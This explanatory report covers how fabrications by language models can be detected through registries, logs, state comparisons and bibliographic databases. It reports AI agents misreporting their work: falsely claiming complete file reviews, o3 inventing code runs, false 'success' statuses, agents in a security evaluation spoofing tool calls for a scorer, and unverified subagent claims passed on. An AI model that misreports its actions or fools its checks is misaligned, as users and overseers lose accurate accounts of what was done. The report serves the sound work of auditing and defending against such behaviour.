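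This check works only if the reviewer knows which columns came from separate measurements. Body mass index fits height and weight exactly in honest data too, because it is calculated from them. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generate valid data for experiments of this kind, but the near-perfect fit does not establish such a general limit. A script that added a separate random error to each column would pass this check.

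Developers of artificial data already use software to remove contradictions. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that propose rules linking the columns of a table, test them and repair generated data until no measured violation remains. According to the paper, its tests establish consistency but not correctness. The method covers only relations within a row, so it would not catch duplicated patient IDs like those in the 2023 trial.

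### What readers of a published table can check

Readers of a scientific paper often see only its summary tables, which give them fewer values to check against each other than the full data would. Some contradictions can still be found in the summary. The GRIM test, for example, checks whether a reported average is possible for the number of participants. If 20 patients each give a whole-number score, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible.

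The underlying rows allow many more checks. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a 2026 review, cites an audit by editors of the journal *Anaesthesia*, who examined individual patients' data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. They found false data in 44% of the trials, so fabricated trial data were already a problem before ChatGPT. The review nevertheless concludes that automatic checks still largely fail to detect artificial data sets, because these can be statistically plausible.

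Without the underlying rows, a detector can look for invented tables by their style. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) compared tables from 1,215 human-written papers on language technology with tables from 1,173 papers that models wrote without running any experiments. The models imitated headings and row labels well, but their numbers fit those headings less well. The detector uses a language model to score how predictable the numbers are compared with the text around them. It also uses simpler features, such as whether neighboring values differ by plausible experimental gains. Its AUROC was 0.987 on papers from GPT-4o, which also generated its training examples, and 0.883 on papers from the newer GPT-5.2. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye reached 0.66.

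A high score from this detector means that the numbers look unusual for a table of that kind, but they may not contradict anything. A real experiment with odd results could also score high. The drop on GPT-5.2 suggests that such stylistic marks change with each new model.

Outside records can expose fabricated data however realistic the data look. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 commentary on genomics, points out that verifying plausible data often requires raw files, instruments or biological samples. *The more you automate, the less you see*, also from 2026, argues that reviewers cannot detect many failures of AI research systems from the final paper alone, including some in which the system replaced the intended data without disclosing it. The fake eye-surgery trial had no trial registry entry and no operating records. Better prompts could have corrected the names and the weekend dates, but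 they could not have created matching hospital records for 300 operations.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build on packages, which are code that other people have published for reuse. Python packages usually come from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript packages from one called npm. When asked for code, language models often name packages to install, and some of these packages do not exist.

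The two registries are close to complete for this purpose. Installation tools look up a name in the registry by default, and the installation fails if the name is missing. A missing entry is therefore much stronger evidence of fabrication than a missing parcel record. Researchers can check hundreds of thousands of answers this way without human judgment.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) examined 576,000 pieces of code generated by 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers counted 205,474 distinct invented names. They then reran 500 prompts that had led to an invented name, ten times each. Socket, a software security company, reports in its summary that 43% of the invented names came back in all ten runs and about 58% in more than one.

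The results suggest a mixture of the peaked and flat distributions described earlier. A name with a probability of 0.9 in each run would appear in all ten only 35% of the time, so many of the 43% must have had a probability close to 1. Asking again would hardly ever expose those names, though it would usually expose the ones that appeared once or not at all. A prompt entered the test only if it had already produced an invented name, and the model is more likely to produce a high-probability name. This biases the sample somewhat toward names that repeat, but the names programmers encounter are biased in the same way.

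One lookup in the registry shows that a package is missing, whether the model would repeat its name every time or never again.

### The same test on newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with five newer models. In April 2026, this independent researcher gave each model the same set of prompts once, which produced 199,840 answers. He checked the package names in November and measured how often they were invented:

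| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst on one measure and best on the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. An answer without code contains no invented package, so these answers lower the share in the last column.

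These rates are about as low as those of the best commercial models in the earlier study, and DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model, doesn't stand out as open models did there. The comparison may favor the newer models, because Churilov removed several kinds of false alarm that the 2024 figures may still include. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so if the newer models saw them in training, their rates would be lower than on fresh questions.

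The five models invented 2,282 distinct names, including 104 that all five invented. Churilov measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of names both invented by the number at least one invented. The overlap averaged 0.219 across all pairs. If two models invented equally many names, that would mean each shared about 36% of its names with the other.

Counting each name once understates how much the models overlap, because the shared names come up more often. The 104 names that every model invented make up less than 5% of the list but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented packages, or 42%. If a programmer found an invented package in one model's code, every other model in the study would often have produced the same name, though not necessarily for the same prompt.

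Churilov suggests that the models produce the same names because they learned from the same tutorials, which often refer to packages informally, or because they extend the same naming conventions too far. Fifty-four of the 104 names differ by one character from a real package, so some may be misspellings rather than fabrications. A registry check can't distinguish the two, because it shows only that a name is missing.

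### Why ground truth needs a date

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%, for the same answers. They compared the names with package lists that Spracklen and colleagues had published in 2025. Anyone could have registered new packages between the making of those lists and April 2026, and a model that named one of them correctly would have counted as inventing it. For the fourth version, Churilov replaced the lists with checks of the live registries and tightened his rules for what counts as a package name. The number of invented mentions fell by a fifth, from 7,955 to 6,363. His breakdown for each model adds up to these totals:

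| Reason for removing a mention | Mentions | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 906 | 57% |
| Name that no registry would accept | 305 | 19% |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 299 | 19% |
| Existence uncertain | 75 | 5% |
| Other | 7 | Under 1% |

Outdated lists thus caused less than a fifth of the correction. Most of it arose because the name a Python program uses to load a package can differ from the name under which the registry lists it. The code was right, but Churilov had looked up the wrong kind of name, so even a complete list would not have prevented these errors.

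Python's standard library causes a similar problem. Its modules come with the language, so they have no entry of their own in the registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that counting these modules as packages raised the measured rate of invention from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov's count was unaffected because none of the names he checked were in the standard library.

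A network error or an overloaded server can also make a lookup fail, so Churilov queried each registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as absent only if all four results agreed, and classed it as unknown if the two methods disagreed. The 14,821 requests produced no server errors, so temporary failures are unlikely to have affected the result.

The checks took place more than six months after the models gave their answers, so a package that existed by then might not have existed when a model named it. Churilov therefore compared the date each existing package first appeared with the date the model named it. If the package was newer than the answer, the model had invented the name and someone had registered it afterwards. A package that someone published on PyPI after the old lists were made and deleted before November 2026 could still look like one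 that never existed.

The remaining rates may still be somewhat too high, because Churilov's table of import names covers about 1,157 common cases and rarer ones still count as inventions. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, tested six models on a standard set of realistic programming tasks. After they accounted for import names, modern models specialized in code invented packages at a rate near zero. The two results can both be right because the tasks differ. Churilov's came from a programmers' forum and from prompts written by a language model, and his rates were higher on the model-written prompts.

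### When someone registers an invented name

If a model invents a software package, a registry lookup can expose the error only until someone registers the name. After that, the lookup shows that a package with that name exists, but not that it does what the model's answer implied. The new package may do something else, contain nothing or carry malicious code. Registering invented names to distribute malicious code is known among security researchers as slopsquatting.

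People do install packages with hallucinated names. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes an experiment in which the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented. The registry recorded about 30,000 downloads in three months, but automated systems probably made some of them, so the number of people misled was likely smaller.

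Registration seems to be rare so far. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 (1.1%) were registered as packages within about six months. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty when he examined them or read their descriptions, and he did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22. Some of the packages may come from researchers or defenders who registered a name to prevent others from using it.

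Churilov could test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them because his list of universal names was accidentally public from April to November 2026. In the main comparison, nobody registered packages under any of 87 published names, while two of 101 similar unpublished names were registered. This is weak evidence that publication is harmless, because with so few names the study could reliably detect only a rise in the registration rate from about 1% to more than 10%.

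Registering invented names also distorts later measurements. Under Churilov's rule, a package counts as real if it existed before the model named it. If someone registers an invented name in May and a model produces it in June, the name counts as real. Measured rates of invention could therefore fall as people register more names, even if the models don't improve. Thirteen of the npm names in his data already show the problem. They had hosted malware, which npm replaced with placeholders before the models named them, so a lookup finds an entry for each but no usable package.

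Other registry data can help where a lookup no longer does. Hillah and colleagues also checked each existing package's age, number of releases, author field and description. On a set of prompts about obscure or invented libraries, these checks flagged ten pieces of code that a plain lookup had passed. They report the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.002), but all ten flags came from two packages, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. They stress that both packages may be legitimate and give each flag a probability of only about 0.3.

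*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports a larger gap. Its detector flagged 179 package mentions, and 90 of those mentions named packages that already existed in the registry, so a plain lookup would have missed them. But a classifier raised those 90 flags because the packages looked suspicious, and nobody confirmed that they were malicious. A single name also accounts for 36 of the 90.

A package's creation date is firmer evidence than its appearance, if someone also recorded the date of the model's answer. A package created after the answer cannot be the one the answer referred to.

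## Agents' false reports and the logs that contradict them

If an agent falsely reports running tests, the records that could contradict it are those kept by the system where it worked, because the tests would have run there. A package registry can't show whether the tests ran, though it can show that a package does not exist.

### The report, the log, the final state and the notes

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund. The agent replies, "I checked your order and refunded $40 to your card," and saves a note for later sessions. Four records now bear on the refund:

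| Record | What writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model | What the agent told the customer |
| Execution log | The platform that runs the tools | Which tools the agent called and what they returned |
| Final state | The systems the tools act on | Whether the payment system holds a $40 refund |
| Notes | The model | What a later session will read about the refund |

Only the log and the final state are independent of the agent's account. This agent's note, like the parcel agent's saved note, only repeats the reply.

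The log and the final state can expose different falsehoods. Suppose an agent reports that it looked up an order and issued a refund. If the payment system holds the refund but the log contains no order lookup, the refund is real and the agent invented the lookup. If the log shows a payment request but the payment system holds no refund, the agent's attempt had no effect. Checking only the final state would miss the invented lookup. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites a study by Cao and colleagues of runs that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes. Between 27% and 78% of those runs broke procedure, for example by skipping a required check or fabricating a communication.

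A log is independent evidence only if the agent cannot write to it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an evaluation organization, that found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the evaluation's scorer to inspect those transcripts.

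Running an agent again is a poor substitute for reading its log. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for hallucinations in agents, describes these hallucinations as hard to capture and reproduce because they are scattered across environments, tasks and steps. A second run may take a different path and never reach the point where the first one went wrong. Even if the second run produced an identical report, that would not show what the agent did in the first run.

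### Unread files in OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues compared agents' reports with their logs in OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files)
- a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 documents)

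The prompts were neutral and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The largest set of files filled 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, so lack of room doesn't explain why the agents running on those models left files unread.

The researchers ran the eight proprietary models in their developers' command-line programs and four open-weight models in Anthropic's program, Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

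Software measured coverage from the tool calls alone. Before the runs, it identified the lines in each file that appeared in no other file, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. It then searched the tool output shown to the agent for those lines. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared there, even if the file had 500 lines. Listing the file's name was not enough. Even by this generous measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

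Claude Opus 4.8 then read each agent's final reply and saved report, along with the list of touched and untouched files, and sorted the 774 incomplete runs into three groups. In 409 runs (52.8%), the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In 213 (27.5%), it made no such claim but did not disclose the gap. In the other 152 (19.6%), it admitted that its review was partial. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, for a total of 80.4%. Unlike the 67.9%, that figure depends on how one model read the reports.

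| Model | Runs with unread files | Falsely claimed a complete review | Did not disclose the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
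| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 42 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 |

Grok-4.6's reports were misleading in 76% of its 82 incomplete runs. Eight contained a false claim, and another 54 did not mention the gap. Counting only false claims would make it look like the most honest model. Claude Opus 5's reports always addressed the scope of its review and had the lowest misleading share, but they contained a false claim in 36 of 61 incomplete runs.

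An agent can overstate its work without inventing any findings. For example, it can report five real defects, give the right file and line for each, and add that it reviewed all 100 files when it opened only 60. A programmer who checks the defects against the code will confirm all five. The only false statement is the number of files reviewed, and only the log contradicts it. If the report makes no claim about the number of files and doesn't mention the 40 unopened ones, it may contain no false statements.

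Some reports did misdescribe what the agent had read. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, supplying a condition missing from the file. It also stated that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. Checking the log would not expose these errors, because the model had opened the file, but comparing the report with the file would.

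### How false claims relate to missed defects

In each task, the researchers planted one to four defects, such as a fraud alarm that triggers no response, and recorded every line needed to identify each one. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the agent reported each defect in its final work.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Did not disclose the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
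| Falsely claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Runs with a false claim missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file, probably because the agents had not read some of the defective lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all its lines had appeared in tool output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

Runs that admitted leaving work unchecked missed the most defects, so an honest report doesn't mean the work was thorough. But its reader knows that someone still has to check the rest. The mix of tasks probably raises these runs' 76.8% miss rate, because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot.

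In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent still saw fewer than half of the unique lines. An agent could therefore falsely claim to have read everything "in full" in a run that OverclaimBench counts as complete.

Agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are other model sessions that report back to the main one. In a second experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required delegation in 600 runs and prohibited it in another 600. Requiring delegation raised the share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of them that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

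Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. But the total number of misleading reports also matters to users, and it fell from 276 to 183. The main agent may also have had more difficulty recognizing which of the remaining reviews were incomplete, because subagents had done much of the reading.

These rates are for long, tedious reviews. The researchers say simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

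### Invented actions and why agents report them

In the file reviews, agents mostly exaggerated how much of a real job they had done. In April 2025, the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 had described actions that were impossible. The report covered more than 1,000 conversations, some led by people and some by AI agents built to look for problems. According to Transluce, o3 often made up actions and justified them at length when challenged. TechSpot describes an example in which o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer.

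Transluce found 71 transcripts with claims of this kind. Its investigators were searching for surprising behavior, so the count does not show how often ordinary users encountered it. The claim could be disproved without knowing the correct result, because the list of o3's tools included none for running code and the calculation on the laptop therefore never took place. Questioning o3 further was less useful, since it could answer with more fabrications.

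Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. If a grader sees only the final answer, a false "I ran the code and got 4.2" can earn as much reward as a real calculation and takes less work. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

The three GPT-5.6 models came after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The training may still have achieved what it targeted, because a model could learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to disclose that it skipped part of a possible one. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes overclaiming.

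### False success

An agent may also report a result that never happened. Advani calls this "false success". He looked for it in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The benchmark compares each run's final state with the one the task should have produced, and 1,730 runs did not match.

Advani then searched the closing message of each failed run for completion phrases, such as "has been processed", and failure phrases, such as "unable". He classified messages with only completion phrases as false successes, those with only failure phrases as honest failures, and all others as ambiguous.

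| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The 616 false successes make up 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. Phrase matching can't fully separate a false claim from a true claim about the wrong action. If an agent cancels a booking that the airline's rules don't allow it to cancel, the final state is wrong, but its message "your booking has been cancelled" is true. Manual checks of 100 runs labeled false successes supported the label in 92 of them.

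In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also verify the state, so a false claim of success is easier to expose during the conversation. Advani suggests that such independent checks may suppress false success. The gap between 3% and 45% is large, but only the telecom domain has this check, and its tasks also differ from those in the other domains in other ways.

In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents work with email, payment and shopping apps and finish by writing a status of "success" or "fail" to a database. Separate tests inspect what changed in the apps. Agents had written "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 runs that failed those tests. Although the status field is part of the final state, it is the agent's own report, so an auditor could not treat it as independent evidence just because it came from a database.

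The 75.8% comes from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani excluded two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish, and 3,120 runs that recorded no status, so the figure is not a failure rate for all of AppWorld.

Judge models that read the agent's run were poor at detecting false success on tau2-bench. Advani tried five models with several kinds of instruction, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 (0.5 is guessing), even when given the full task specification. Confident wording raised the judges' completion ratings whether or not the agent had succeeded. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on unseen tasks, but it needed training runs already graded against the final state. Querying the database directly, where possible, gives better evidence than either method.

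### Comparing the state before and after

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) presents a benchmark of 224 tasks, scored by querying the service after the agent has worked in it. The agents use copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Software records every table in the service before and after each run and lists the items added, deleted and changed. An agent passes a task only if the list contains every required change and no unexplained ones.

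Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, and the agent reports that it did. If a comparison of the calendar before and after shows a new event on Thursday and no change on Tuesday, the agent copied the meeting instead of moving it. Checking only for the Thursday event would have missed this error. If the calendar didn't change at all, the agent's report is entirely false.

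The second outcome resembles a run by Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had to collect files in a Box "hub". Box had published the interface for hubs in July 2025, after the training data of most of the tested models ended. Without documentation, the model tried an older feature called Collections, received empty responses, and then claimed it had finished. With the documentation, it created the hub, added the files and checked the contents.

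Missing knowledge seems to have contributed to false reports more widely. When Pysklo and colleagues supplied the relevant documentation, the share of runs with hallucination errors fell by 21.2 percentage points. A language model assigned those error labels, and the category includes more than false claims of completion. The scores for completed work, which depend only on comparing states, rose by 19.0 points on the hub tasks and 3.4 on other Box tasks.

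### What users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for false reports that users had noticed themselves, rather than those found in benchmark runs set up to be checked. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and had a model find and classify complaints about how agents carried out their work. Of the 6,623 failures it found, 679 (10.3%) were agents misreporting their own actions. In one case, an agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later discovered that one had not changed.

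The 10.3% is a share of complaints, not of agent runs. It excludes false reports that nobody noticed, and the classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample. According to Smyth and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes in a different collection, which covered 20,574 coding sessions.

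Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure. Participants rated the failures they considered more severe as harder to notice. People who had not experienced a failure rated it as harder to notice than those who had. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. Still, the ratings suggest that public complaints underrepresent the most serious false reports.

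### Receipts for tool calls

A platform can automate some of this checking. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that issues a receipt for each tool call. The platform's software carries out the call and records an identifier, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and selected facts, such as senders' names. It also stores a hash of the input and a hash of the output. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it will almost certainly change if the data change.

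The software then signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. If the model cites a call that never happened, the platform finds no matching receipt. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the platform can flag the difference. The model also has to label each claim as a direct result, an inference or another type, so that "Alice seems worried" is not mistaken for something written in an email.

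According to Basu's paper, changing any recorded field, including the number of results, invalidates the signature. But the paper's signature formula covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipt could therefore change the number of results without invalidating the signature. An auditor could recover the right number only if the platform had also kept the raw output.

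In tests, the system detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. The researcher had inserted these errors into otherwise correct responses, for instance by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". Agents' own errors may be less clear-cut, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the system would do in ordinary use.

A valid receipt shows that a certain tool returned a certain output at a certain time, which leaves several ways for the agent's report to be false:

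- The output may be wrong or incomplete. The agent that totaled half a sales table would have held a valid receipt for the truncated read.
- An empty result can mean a failed search. If the parcel agent had replied that the carrier had no record of the parcel, a receipt with zero results would have supported it, although the lookup had merely returned no data.
- The summary may be unfair. An agent that reads 100 customer reviews and quotes the only five favorable ones can back every quotation with a receipt.

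Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic method that can prove, without repeating the calculation, that a particular model produced an output. Basu points out that a model can run exactly as designed and still produce a false answer, and the proof would then certify only that the answer came from that model.

### What a tamper-evident log can't show

A log is tamper-evident if changes to it leave a trace. In one common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. This design cannot reveal an event that was never logged.

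Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes integrity from completeness. In the paper's hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent logs what it sends, an authorization server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. The server and gateway logs don't depend on the agent's account.

For one email, all three records show the same recipient, the same attachment and an approval three seconds before sending. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. For a third email, the agent's log shows no approval and the server has lost its records for that hour, so nobody can tell whether it was approved.

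A single unapproved email was enough to disprove the claim that every external email had approval. Supporting the claim would require records that cover every external email and show approval for each. The agent's log can't show whether it includes them all, but the gateway's records can, provided that every external email has to pass through the gateway. Even then, the records would not show what the person who clicked "approve" had understood.

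In Basu's system the platform holds the signing key, which prevents the model from forging a receipt but not the company that runs the platform. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) addresses the same problem among human researchers. It proposes that software observe each experiment and that a party with no stake in the paper sign the record. The proposed system also registers failed and interrupted runs, so researchers cannot report only their best run and hide the rest.

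Keita and Homan acknowledge gaps that would also affect agent logs. The system cannot detect experiments run outside it, and a script can do heavy but meaningless calculations while printing numbers chosen in advance. The signature would then correctly certify that the script ran and printed those numbers.

### False notes and reports passed between agents

A false note in an agent's memory can affect every session that reads it, whereas a false report to a customer may do its harm only once. The 2025 survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* describes agents that trust stored memory without validating it, and so act on outdated, fabricated or confused entries. It distinguishes errors in retrieving memories, such as recalling something the store does not contain, from errors in updating them, such as wrongly changing or deleting an entry.

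*HaluMem* (2025) separately tests how a memory system extracts facts from a conversation, updates its store, and uses the store to answer questions. The benchmark contains about 15,000 memory items and 3,500 questions, with conversations averaging 1,500 or 2,600 turns per user. Existing systems tended to make errors while extracting and updating, and these errors accumulated and carried over into the answers. Testing only the final answers would not have shown where the errors began, because a wrong answer can match a store that is already wrong.

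If an agent adds a false note once every 50 sessions on average and never checks old notes, it will have about four false notes after 200 sessions. If each session instead includes a check against an independent record, with a 10% chance of removing each false note, the average number levels off at 0.02 / 0.1, or 0.2. Even a weak check can keep the notes fairly clean if it runs regularly, but it has to use something other than the notes.

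Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent with a partial check of this kind. The agent plays a Pokémon game and keeps its goals and recent actions in the text it works from. Every 100 turns, it replaces the list of actions with a summary. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini reads the same text, criticizes the agent's play and tries to point out hallucinations.

This critic works from the same summaries, so it cannot independently check the earlier part of the game. If a summary falsely records that the agent picked up a key, and the actions it summarized are no longer available, the critic may find nothing in the text that contradicts it. The agent gets better evidence from the game itself, which provides a screenshot and some data from its memory. These can contradict a false note about the current position, but not necessarily one about a room the agent left hours ago.

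Fabrications can also pass from one agent to another. A main agent usually knows what a subagent did only from the subagent's report, so it can repeat a false claim without inventing anything itself. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OverclaimBench avoided this problem by collecting the subagents' own tool calls and outputs. A company that keeps only the main agent's log would have the subagent's message but no record of whether the subagent did the work.

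A platform could make notes easier to check by storing each one with the identifier of the tool call it came from. A later session could then compare the note with the log, unless someone had deleted the log.

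## Invented references that enter the scholarly record

An invented reference in a published paper can mislead far more people than a false note in an agent's memory, because other authors and citation indexes copy from reference lists. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models across 40 research fields and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of the references they produced, depending on the model.

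### Checking a reference

A reference usually gives authors, a title, a journal or conference and a year. Many also give an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each paper. Checking software splits the reference into these fields, looks up the identifier and searches bibliographic databases for the title, allowing for small differences in spelling. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) audited 5,514 references in 50 survey papers on AI this way, using DOI lookups, two databases and approximate text matching.

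A failed search is reason to suspect that a reference was invented, but it isn't proof. Small journals and works in languages other than English are often missing from the databases, and the software sometimes mistakes a journal's name for a paper's title.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 113,588 references from papers on computing education. Automatic checks and a first manual screening left 464 suspect references, whose listed authors did not match the title or whose title was missing from the database Semantic Scholar. Repeated manual searches confirmed only 30 of these as invented. The researchers counted a reference as invented only if they found positive evidence that it was false, such as a page number on which no paper begins, so they may have missed a few.

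The databases contain errors too. Among 828 references with apparent author errors, the most common problem (229 cases) was in the publisher's own data. The reference was correct in the published PDF but garbled in the database, where the author name "Chesñevar", for instance, became "Ches nevar".

### An estimate from 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the number of invented references without deciding which individual ones were invented. They measured what share of references matched no known work before language models came into wide use, and how far that share rose afterwards. Their data came from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review, and the fourth, PubMed Central, holds published papers, mostly in medicine and biology.

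| Collection | References examined | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

A search of two large databases matched 95.1% of the references by title. A language model then removed references to news articles and other non-academic sources and corrected titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers searched Google Scholar for those. The share that still matched nothing was small and fairly steady until late 2022, then rose, growing fastest from mid-2024.

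Zhao and colleagues treated the rise since November 2022 as the share of invented references. They adjusted for the journals that papers cited, so that a shift toward poorly indexed journals would not look like invention. They estimated a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025, using a fitted growth curve for the months after August, when their data ended.

PubMed Central accounts for 64% of the August estimate, and its figure of 8,140 comes from a 10% sample of papers. The researchers evidently scaled up the sample result, since 8,140 is 0.27% of about 3 million references and the sample averages fewer than 300,000 references a month. Any bias in the sample would therefore affect most of the total.

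Language models are the most likely cause of the rise. arXiv fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (correlation 0.44). Eight students checked 100 unmatched references from each collection by hand, without language models, and the share they judged non-existent broadly agreed with the estimates.

The true number could be considerably higher, because the method checks only titles and so counts a reference with a real title and false authors as valid. Of the 30 invented references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 were of this kind. This is a small sample from one field, but it is enough to doubt Zhao and colleagues' view that such cases are relatively minor.

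### Why the method cannot identify individual inventions

Suppose 0.3% of references matched nothing in 2022 and 0.7% match nothing now. In a month with one million references, 7,000 are unmatched, and the method attributes 4,000 of them to invention. The other 3,000 are the ordinary failures that the 2022 rate would lead one to expect. If u is the earlier unmatched rate and ε is the rise since then, the probability that an unmatched reference is invented is:

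p = ε / (ε + u) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 57%

Every unmatched reference from that month has the same estimated 57% chance of being fabricated, whether it names an obscure Portuguese journal or a conference that never took place. Estimates of excess deaths in an epidemic have the same limitation, since they can show that 4,000 more people died than usual but not which deaths the epidemic caused. An editor who rejected papers because they contained unmatched references would wrongly treat 43% of those references as fabricated.

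### What moderators and journals let through

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before posting them. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that the moderators had rejected and found that, by August 2025, 2.2% of the references in such submissions were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But far more papers are accepted than rejected, so an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still reached the site. Moderators do not normally examine reference lists, so the 78.8% figure reflects how many invented references appear in papers with no other obvious fault, not how well a reference check would work.

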